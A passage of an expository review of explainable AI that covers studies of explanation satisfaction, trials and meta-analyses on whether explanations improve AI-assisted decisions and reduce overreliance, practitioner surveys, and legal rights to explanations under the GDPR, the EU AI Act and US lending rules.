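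Interviews with clinicians partly support Miller's view that explanations must fit their audience. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician would look for an explanation if the AI's risk estimate differed from their own, but probably not if the two matched. This clinician was implicitly asking a contrastive question, "why this rather than what I expected?"

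Fitting an explanation to the hearer's beliefs can also hide a model's mistakes. One doctor quoted in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". If the model had relied on a scanner's label instead of the patient's lungs, a faithful explanation would have fitted the doctor's beliefs badly, but it would have revealed the mistake. Other clinicians in the study, however, said a plausible explanation could make them rethink their own view.

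### Satisfaction with explanations of AI

Malin Eiband and colleagues adapted the photocopier experiment in 2019, using a prototype that recommended meals. Three groups got no explanation, an empty explanation or a real one. The empty explanations produced about as much trust as the real ones. With only 30 participants, the study was far too small to show that the two kinds of explanation are equally effective, but it shows that a rise in trust doesn't by itself prove that users have learned anything.

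In 2021 Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for an illusion of explanatory depth among people without technical training who used SHAP attributions. The participants, 40 in a supervised study and 107 online, saw explanations of single predictions and had to work out how the model behaved in general. They became less confident in their understanding when the researchers examined that understanding. Some of this could be the general loss of confidence that Meyers and colleagues found. But inferring general behavior from single cases is also difficult, because an input can count for more in one case than in another, as a clean record does in the lender's formula.

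Many studies use the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, which Robert Hoffman and colleagues developed during the DARPA programme. Users rate how much they agree with a short list of statements, for example that the explanation has sufficient detail, seems complete and helps them understand how the system works. Hoffman and colleagues defined satisfaction as the degree to which users *feel* that they understand. Users who can't see the model can't know whether an explanation of it is complete, so their ratings of completeness are only impressions.

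Other studies use their own questions. The examples in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) range from satisfaction with a system's output to whether an explanation "is long and uses more words than required". These questions measure different things, so their results are hard to combine. *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* reviewed 229 studies with human participants and found the same problem with trust. Researchers usually asked people how much they trusted a system, and few used a standard scale.

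Some medical studies show clearly what people like. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* studied 63 surgeons and physicians who order blood before operations. They rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that they would like to use the system frequently. The average was 2.97 when they saw only its result, 3.63 when they also saw a SHAP chart, and 4.08 when the chart came with a clinical interpretation. Ríos-Díaz (2026), in *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, had 275 Spanish health professionals rate 16 descriptions of AI systems. Explainability had a large effect on trust (0.63), as did a familiar interface (0.71) and the approval of colleagues (0.64), but stated accuracy had only a small one (0.10). The systems were imaginary, so the professionals trusted explainable systems more without being able to check any explanations. The effect of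 accuracy may depend on which levels the descriptions included.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom thought it important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians rated a box around the suspicious area together with a written report more highly than the other formats. When the AI's diagnosis was false, 50% of participants trusted it. That figure covers all the formats and doesn't measure how many would have trusted the same diagnoses with no explanation, so it can't show that the explanations caused this trust.

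What satisfies people also depends on their role. In a clinical-scenario study, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (November 2026), physicians and patient proxies (people standing in for patients) both valued explanations that gave causes and mechanisms, but the proxies were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. One possible reason is that a patient who hears "with lower blood pressure, your risk would have been normal" learns what to aim for, while a physician already knows that and wants to check the diagnosis. The result supports offering patients counterfactuals, but a patient could be equally satisfied with one that misdescribes the model, or with one that describes the model correctly but is wrong about the disease.

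### Is the feeling of understanding evidence?

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that feeling that one understands something is poor evidence that one does. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth, and doctors who blamed illness on an imbalance of fluids, presumably had the same feeling as people with correct theories. Trout attributed much of this feeling to overconfidence and hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as having been predictable once it is known. After Ben was refused, "you missed payments" may make the decision seem inevitable, although savings would have reversed it.

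*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) uses Keil's experiments to extend this worry to scientists. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may mistake information they could easily get from a search engine or an AI for their own knowledge, and predicts that such illusions will grow as access gets easier. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) replies that explanations of a complex world are always incomplete, so incompleteness alone doesn't make understanding an illusion. Heck recommends treating explanations as provisional and testing them, for instance by registering predictions in advance.

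In a 1998 essay, the psychologist Alison Gopnik compared the satisfaction of finding an explanation to sexual pleasure. Evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but people can enjoy it when it doesn't. Likewise, the pleasure of explaining drives children and scientists to look for causes, which gives them better theories over time, even though a false theory can feel just as good as a true one. Gopnik therefore agrees with Trout that the feeling doesn't guarantee truth, but still considers it useful.

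Lombrozo's work gives some support to Gopnik. In 2010 Joseph Williams and Lombrozo showed people two kinds of robot. An obvious rule sorted six of the eight examples correctly, and a subtler one sorted all eight. People who had to explain why each robot belonged to its category were more likely to find the subtler rule than people who described the robots. Trying to explain seems to make people look for patterns that cover every case. But in 2013, when Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder used patterns with exceptions, explaining made learning worse because people held on to a rule that didn't fully work.

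These experiments concern the act of explaining, but Ben only receives an explanation. In 2022 Emily Liquin and Lombrozo studied how satisfied people were with explanations they received. People were more satisfied when they thought they had learned more, and satisfaction made them more curious about related questions. But it was only weakly related to how much they had learned, as measured by tests. This fits Gopnik's claim that the feeling drives inquiry, and supports Trout's doubt that it is good evidence of understanding.

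Satisfaction with an explanation is stronger evidence that it is true when true explanations satisfy people much more often than false ones do. Suppose half the explanations a lender gives are true, and applicants find 70% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones satisfying. An explanation that satisfies an applicant then has a 54% chance of being true, up from 50%. The gap between good and bad explanations can also be small in experiments. Väth and colleagues' participants gave good explanations an average of 0.89 on a seven-point scale and gave bad ones, which explained nothing, an average of 0.20.

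Gopnik's argument also depends on feedback from the world. A child with a wrong theory about a toy will eventually see the toy do something unexpected. But Ben may apply for one loan in ten years, and will probably never learn whether the reason he was given was the real one. If the lender also tests several styles of explanation and keeps the one with the highest ratings, it will favour whatever raises ratings, including features unrelated to truth. The link between satisfaction and truth could then be even weaker than it is in ordinary life.

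### One sentence about two models

Suppose a second lender uses a model that refuses everyone who has missed payments. Ben applies to both lenders with the same facts, and both refuse him. Each tells him, "We don't lend to people who have missed payments." This is true of the second model but false of the first. Ben hears the same explanation with the same beliefs and the same result, so he has no reason to rate the two differently. His ratings can't show which explanation is true, whatever the questionnaire asks and however many applicants in his position are surveyed.

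His rating is still useful for finding out whether the sentence was clear, whether it answered his question and whether he would like to know more. He would have to learn something about the models to find out whether the sentence was true. For example, if both lenders let him resubmit his application with savings added, the first would approve it and the second would refuse it.

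## Controlled trials of whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers test whether explanations help people perform a task by randomly choosing which participants see explanations and comparing the groups' performance. They mainly use two designs. In a model-prediction trial, participants predict the model's output for a new case. In an assisted-decision trial, participants see the model's advice and then make a decision, which the researchers score against the right answer. For example, an assisted-decision trial of the lender's model could give loan officers the files of past borrowers and the model's recommendations, and ask them who repaid. A loan officer who can predict the model's output perfectly might still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

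A trial of explanations should compare advice with an explanation to the same advice without one. Suppose loan officers are right 60% of the time without help, 72% with a model's recommendation, and 73% with the recommendation and an explanation. A trial that left out the recommendation-only group would show a gain of 13 percentage points, but the explanation added only one.

### The average effect

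Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on assisted decisions. The comparison of explained advice with advice alone covered about 7,700 participants. Each effect is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much accuracy varies from person to person.

| Explained advice compared with | Effect in standard deviations | 95% interval |
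|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice alone, all studies | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Advice alone, low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Advice alone, some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Advice alone, high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Advice alone, feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Advice alone, examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Advice alone, counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

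If accuracy typically varies by 10 percentage points between people, an effect of 0.09 raises accuracy by 0.9 points, or about one more correct decision in 110. A randomly chosen person with explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person without them about 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% if explanations made no difference. An effect of 0.52 would raise accuracy by about 5 points, so most of the benefit of explained advice seems to come from the advice rather than the explanation.

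Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated four studies as having a high risk of bias, mostly because of how they assigned people to groups or selected results to report. Without them, the effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant. Haag counted a study as low risk if its only fault was the lack of a published analysis plan, so the criteria for low risk were not especially strict. For the middle group, the paper gives a p-value of 0.02 but an interval that includes zero, so it is unclear whether that effect is significant. A standard test found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

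Attributions are the only type of explanation with a significant effect, but this doesn't show that they work better than examples or counterfactuals. The intervals for those two are wide, and the differences between the three types were not significant. The estimated effect of counterfactuals was near zero, but these trials only tested whether they help someone classify a case. They did not test recourse, such as whether a counterfactual helps an applicant like Ben get a loan.

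An earlier meta-analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), found no effect of explanations beyond that of the AI's advice. It included only nine articles, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as 0.09. A single trial would need about 1,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Most trials have fewer than 100 per group, so a result of "no significant difference" in one of them rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

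### Following advice that is right and advice that is wrong

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose a decision has two options. Let *p* be the share of advice that is right, *r* how often people follow right advice, and *w* how often they follow wrong advice. Their accuracy is

*pr* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*).

If *p* is the share of advice that is right, and people follow right advice at rate *r* and wrong advice at rate *w*, an explanation that raises *r* by Δ*r* and *w* by Δ*w* changes accuracy by *p*Δ*r* − (1 − *p*)Δ*w*. For example, if 70% of the advice is right and people follow all of it 5 points more often, accuracy rises by 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 points, even though they are no better at telling right advice from wrong. If only half the advice were right, the same change would gain nothing. Researchers therefore also measure overreliance, which is following wrong advice.

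Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Their 320 participants judged either whether a person in US census records earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers expected persuasive explanations to lower accuracy, but accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups.

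Reliance was significantly higher with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone, but the increase tapered off when the explanations were extremely persuasive. An exploratory analysis suggested that people followed both right and wrong predictions more often, and that in some groups the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions. About 30% of participants who saw the model's predictions alone or with neutral explanations were more accurate than the model, compared with about 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

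*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (November 2026) reports a trial in which explanations in ordinary language raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against reading these results as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

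In earlier studies, the model was often much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it would have improved their results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) instead used models about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT), with about 100 people in each group. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Adding highlights to the words ranked as most important by LIME gave 88%. Adding explanations brought no significant improvement on any task, even when an expert wrote them. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining only the model's answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong.

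### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

Trials that ask people to predict a model's output have also found few clear benefits. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods on text and tabular data. According to *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants in one of the tests studied 16 examples with explanations, then predicted the model's output for new cases without explanations, since an explanation shown with a new case could give away the answer. LIME helped people predict the output of a model that used tabular data, and a method based on typical cases helped them predict how an altered input would change the output. The study found no clear evidence of other benefits, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped.

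*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that calculated a weighted sum of either two or eight facts about each apartment. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. The predictions were the same in every group, so any difference between them had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

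People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were best at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. Everyone would have done better, on average, by accepting the predictions. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see this weight corrected the error less than people who couldn't.

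The visible weights described the model exactly, so the failure wasn't due to an inaccurate explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. In their fourth experiment, a warning that the apartment was unusual removed the disadvantage. Still, the researchers had designed the test by reading the weights and noticing that the model overvalued bathrooms. A readable model can therefore help people look for faults, even if it doesn't help them price one apartment after another.

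### Why explanations often fail to help

Explanations may persuade people by making advice sound competent, whether or not it is right. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this in an experiment where 200 people classified prices. Explanations increased trust in the AI's competence and made people feel that the AI was more responsible for the decision. Both changes were associated with abandoning a correct judgement for wrong advice. But explanations also had a direct effect that made people less likely to accept wrong advice. Because the experiment randomised only the explanations, it is weaker evidence about the effects of trust and feelings of responsibility.

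Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose instead that people weigh effort against reward. Checking an explanation is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than doing the task unaided and if a right answer matters enough. Otherwise, people may simply accept the advice. The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. For some groups, it also highlighted its path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

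The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, on a 50 × 50 grid, but not in small or medium ones, where finding the way out took less effort. Writing the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") removed the benefit, because people had to trace each step. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. The written directions didn't increase overreliance compared with the suggestion alone, which is evidence against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting.

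Maze paths are an unusually favourable kind of explanation, because anyone can check them against the maze. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that explanations help decisions only as far as they let people verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow this, whatever the explanation method. For example, a loan officer may read that the model refused Ben because he had neither savings nor a clean record. This tells the officer exactly why the model refused him, but not whether the refusal was right, because the officer could already see both facts in Ben's file and neither settles whether he would have repaid.

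People should follow wrong advice more often if explanations mainly persuade, and less often if explanations make the advice easier to check. The results depend on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, first had 27 people solve visual puzzles in stages. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw its explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

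In a separate trial with LSAT questions, explanations from GPT-5 made a large difference. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time in every group.

| What people saw with LSAT questions | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
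| Answer and GPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

We would expect this if an argument in words is easier to check against a logic question than against a visual pattern. But ease of checking can't be the only reason, because the expert explanations, taken from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, helped much less on the same kind of question. Each group had only 20 people, and the paper prints identical test statistics for accuracy and for correcting errors, so at least one set is probably wrong. Still, a gain of 24 points is large enough to justify a bigger trial.

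Haag favours a broader version of the same idea, called cognitive fit, which holds that an explanation helps when its form suits the mental work a task requires. This could explain why no type of explanation did best across all tasks. But researchers have to specify in advance which forms suit which tasks, because otherwise they can attribute any result to good or bad fit.

### Remedies for overreliance

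*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept advice. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI with 75% accuracy gave suggestions and explanations. Some people saw these immediately. Others saw them only after making an initial decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

| When the AI was wrong | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
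|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Explained advice shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Decide first, wait or click | 27% | 48% |

The remedies recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing wrong advice. Across all the meals, however, people chose the right ingredient about as often with the remedies (57%) as without them (56%). The three remedies didn't differ significantly from one another. On the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, the gain when the advice was wrong was significant only among people who said they enjoyed hard thinking. Every group that got advice also got explanations, so the trial doesn't show whether explanations themselves improve decisions.

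In one of their experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also had participants decide first, pricing every apartment before they learned that they would see a model. Those who then saw the model's weights were no worse at correcting its large errors than those who didn't. Guessing first may have made participants notice the unusual number of bathrooms, and it also gave them their own estimate to stick to.

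Showing evidence for and against the model's answer has had less success. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* tested this by highlighting, for some participants, both the words that supported the model's answer and the words that supported the opposite. In a pilot study, this seemed to make people less likely to accept wrong answers than one-sided highlighting did, but in the main study it didn't significantly change overall accuracy. When both sides were shown only if the model was unsure, people agreed with its uncertain answers less often, but again they were no more accurate overall. One reason may be that people get no warning when the model is confident but wrong.

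*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice. It classed the effects of the interventions, which included explanations, as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. An intervention that makes people more sceptical of all advice will also make them reject some good advice, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

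### Who took part, and what the trials measured

Twenty of those 22 studies used novices. A doctor who has read thousands of scans might be able to check an explanation that a layperson wouldn't understand, but might also have less to learn from it. The sessions were also short. Marusich and colleagues' participants made 20 decisions each after a little practice, whereas a loan officer who used a model for years could learn where it tends to fail.

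Haag's average covers only accuracy in choosing between fixed options, not decision time, confidence or mental effort. It also excludes model-prediction trials and studies in which people saw explanations only after a task, to help them learn for the next one. None of these figures measures whether an explanation would help Ben correct a mistake in his file or help an engineer find a fault before anyone used the model.

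The models in these trials are also older or weaker than those people now use. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and thought the text similar enough that the results would probably not change much, but didn't test this on people. Many trials also simulate an AI or choose questions so that it is wrong 20–40% of the time, because participants need enough errors to catch. If a model makes far fewer errors, blindly following it will usually beat checking it, and a trial will need many more decisions to show whether explanations help when it is wrong.

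## Surveys of practice and legal rights to an explanation

Trials show how explanations affect decisions on tasks that researchers choose. Surveys can show what people want from explanations at work and how they check those explanations. Law and ethics determine what a lender owes an applicant it refuses, and all of these questions predate machine learning.

### Rules without their reasons

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed MYCIN at Stanford University in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. The program had several hundred rules, each stating how strongly certain findings supported a conclusion. To decide whether an organism was present, it worked backwards, looking for rules that would establish this and asking the doctor for the findings those rules required. A doctor who typed WHY saw the rule behind the current question, and one who typed HOW saw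 the rules that had led to a conclusion. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, note that systems like this were easy to interpret because they applied their rules exhaustively and deterministically.

In a 1981 survey by Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, physicians ranked the ability to explain advice among their most important requirements for a computer system that gives clinical advice. Hardly any doctors used these systems at the time, so the physicians were reporting what they expected to need rather than what had helped them.

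MYCIN's explanations were faithful, because the rules it displayed were the ones it had used. But they left out the reasoning behind the rules, as William Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students with them. One rule was not to give tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug binds to growing teeth and bones and stains the teeth, but the program worked without this knowledge, so nobody had put it in. A doctor who knows the reason can tell when to break the rule, for instance if a child might die and no other drug will work. Another rule checked that a patient was over 17 before checking for alcoholism. The order stopped the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic, but the explanation presented age as just another medical condition.

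William Swartout found the same gap in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The program could report that it had reduced a dose because the patient's calcium was high, but not why calcium mattered. His system, XPLAIN (1983), generated the advice program from medical facts and principles and recorded how it did so. With that record, it could also explain that high calcium makes the drug more likely to cause a dangerous heart rhythm.

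Another solution was to separate explaining from problem-solving, as in the 1989 system REX, which Mattioli and colleagues also describe. A separate explainer can give a clearer account than a list of rules, but that account may not match the steps the program took. Post hoc explanations of neural networks carry the same risk.

A trace of the lender's formula would show Ben that he scored 30 and needed 60, but not why the pass mark is 60 or why a clean record is worth three times as much to an applicant on a high income. In Clancey's examples, an expert knew the reason and had left it out. If the lender fitted its points to past loans, there may be no reason beyond a pattern in the data.

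### What researchers study and what practitioners do

In 2020 Umang Bhatt and colleagues published interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Most of the organisations that used explanation methods did so to help their own engineers find faults in a model, not for the people affected by its decisions. The survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests a somewhat wider audience. Of their 34 respondents, who could give several answers, 61.8% had meant their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50.0% for experts in other fields and 29.4% for non-experts. The participants in the two studies differ too much for this to show a trend.

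Respondents chose a method mainly because it was easy to use or well documented (52.9%) or because it was popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% cited rigorous research behind it. They used different ways to check whether an explanation was correct.

| How respondents checked explanations | Share | What the check can show |
|---|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% | Whether they fit what experts believe |
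| Ran sanity checks from the subject area | 38.2% | Whether they are obviously wrong |
| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% | Depends on the measure |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | Whether people like them or do better with them |
| Didn't check, but they matched expectations | 14.7% | Nothing |
| Didn't check, and weren't sure | 8.8% | Nothing |

The most common check is whether an explanation is plausible. A credit expert would agree that missed payments are a reason to refuse a loan, and so would approve the loan officer's sentence about Ben even though it is false. Of the respondents, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to users. Fitting the methods into their existing work was difficult for 38.2%.

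Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately, and only one person said they hadn't helped at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about tools they misunderstood. The sample is also small. Even if the 34 respondents had been chosen at random, the true share who couldn't check quality might be anywhere from 29% to 61%. They weren't, and 24 worked at universities, so the survey is weak evidence about banks or hospitals.

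The favourable ratings are compatible with the small effects found in trials, because over half the respondents wanted to find patterns in data or improve a model, and the trials measured neither. An attribution that leads an engineer to a mislabelled column is useful even if it is partly wrong, because the engineer can check the column.

The group's survey of literature from the same period found that 77% of the 617 papers proposed a new method as their main contribution, and 17% proposed a new way of measuring explanations. While 76% claimed to show a concrete practical benefit, only 11% included a user study. The pattern was similar at two more specialised conferences, on computer vision and language, although user studies were more common there (19% and 20%). The sample did not include conferences on human–computer interaction, where such studies are more common.

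Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that read the papers, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22. A sample of 25 is too small to measure the model's accuracy well, and errors matter most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly answered yes one time in ten, something that no paper did would be reported at 10%. The large difference between 77% and 11% is much more reliable than either figure alone.

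Afroogh and colleagues describe Hoffman's review of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, chosen from 165 articles because they actually produced explanations. Hoffman sorted the explanations into seven kinds, from pointing out surface features to letting users explore the system and adapt it. Interactive explanations helped people most in making sense of a system but were used least.

### A checklist and the objections to it

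Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has developed methods before deciding what they are for. They propose that authors and reviewers ask five questions of every paper:

- Does it define precisely what it wants to explain, for whom and for what use?
- Could an experiment show that its main claim is false?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its aim?
- Does it describe a concrete use in the real world?
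- Does it test the explanation with people in that setting?

Their main example of a good definition is the counterfactual explanation, because anyone can check whether a proposed change reverses a decision and whether a smaller change would also reverse it. They criticize a paper that claims to extract "human-understandable concepts" from a model without defining what a concept is.

They also want researchers to test the measures used in place of user studies. Many papers assume that a short explanation is better than a long one. A lender could test this by checking whether applicants who receive shorter explanations catch more of the mistakes in their files. If they do, length could be used to compare new explanations for applicants without another user study, though it may not show which explanations help an engineer.

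Finally, they ask designers to specify who can act on an explanation and what that person can change. Ben can correct his file, a loan officer may be able to overrule the model, and only the developer can change its weights. Ben can't use an explanation that identifies a faulty weight unless someone else is obliged to listen to him.

One of the three objections the paper answers is that many existing methods are too flawed to build foundations on. The authors reply that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods, and can be goals and tests for future ones. Another objection is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now, whereas foundations may take years. The authors accept this but think that clear principles save more effort in the long run. They don't ask anyone to stop developing methods, and they exempt work on the insides of networks that aims at scientific understanding.

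The remaining objection is that deep learning succeeded before anyone had a theory of it, so explainable AI might too. Advocates of formal definitions answer that deep learning had benchmarks on which everyone could see progress. This is their strongest argument, but it supports better tests more than formal definitions, because researchers could count how many photographs a network labelled correctly without defining vision.

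The survey also can't show that a lack of definitions causes practitioners' difficulties. Nine other respondents had used only interpretable models, where the explanation is the model itself, yet three of them said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their answers suggest that a precise definition of faithfulness wouldn't solve the whole problem.

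### "Meaningful information" under European data protection law

Only three of the 34 practitioners named compliance with regulations as a goal, but lenders are often legally required to explain a refusal.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in 2017 that the regulation contained no right to have a particular decision explained, only a right to general information about how the system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information about the logic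 would hardly be meaningful if it didn't help people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled this in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because the agency, using an automated assessment, had rated the customer's finances as too weak. The agency said its method was a trade secret.

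The court held that Article 15 gives a right to an explanation. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result, which a counterfactual explanation can do. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

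The ruling requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. The word "actually" excludes a plausible story about how lenders usually decide, and the remark about formulas excludes the printout of weights. The explanation doesn't have to reproduce the model on every possible input, so Rao's theorem about simplified explanations is no obstacle. But the court didn't say how a company should show that its description is accurate. This is easy for the lender's formula, but for a large network the company would have to rely on tests like those researchers use, with the same weaknesses.

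The right also depends on the decision being automated. If a loan officer studies Ben's file and is free to disagree with the model, the lender can argue that this part of Article 15 doesn't apply. In 2023 the same court limited this argument in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A lender whose officer almost always follows the model would therefore probably still have a duty to explain.

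### The right in the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024), reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also covers decisions that people make with a model's help. It applies to the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling it may mainly be useful where a person makes the final decision.

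BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, campaigned for this right. It argues that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision without knowing the reasons for it, so what they learn under Article 86 must be enough to let them do so. On that view, if Ben were told that "the model's score was one of several factors", he would know the system's role but not enough to contest the result.

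It is less clear when Ben can use the right. Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025) told consumers that Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then postponed much of the Act's third chapter, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in the ninth chapter, as the European Commission's *Article 86* page shows, so the August date still stands for it. But the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

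This has two possible readings. The first is that Article 86 depends only on the list in Annex III, so the right already exists. The reasons for the delay give this reading some support, because a lender doesn't need the late technical standards or the missing national authorities to tell Ben why it refused him. The second is that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so the right doesn't apply to any system until then.

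Another amended provision exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless the system's design changes significantly from that date onward. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the exemption extends to Article 86, so a private lender that keeps an old model unchanged might never owe Ben an explanation under the AI Act. Until a court settles this, the GDPR gives him the stronger claim, provided that the decision was automated.

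### The reasons US lenders must give

In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, long before they used neural networks. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Citing internal standards or a failure to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, even if the applicant won't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

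Under the commentary, lenders may choose the principal reasons in more than one way. They may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These methods can give different answers for Ben. The two applicants who only just passed, with scores of 60 and 70, both have savings, worth 40 points, but only one has a clean record, worth 20. Ben has no points for either, so his lack of savings comes first. But suppose that 90% of all applicants have clean records and 20% have savings. The averages are then 18 points for a clean record and 8 for savings, even before dividing up the 40-point bonus, so his missed payments come first. Lenders can therefore legally choose the baseline, the same choice that affects Shapley values and integrated gradients.

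| Law | When it covers Ben | What the lender must tell him |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The decision is automated, or draws strongly on an automated score | The procedure and principles actually applied to his data |
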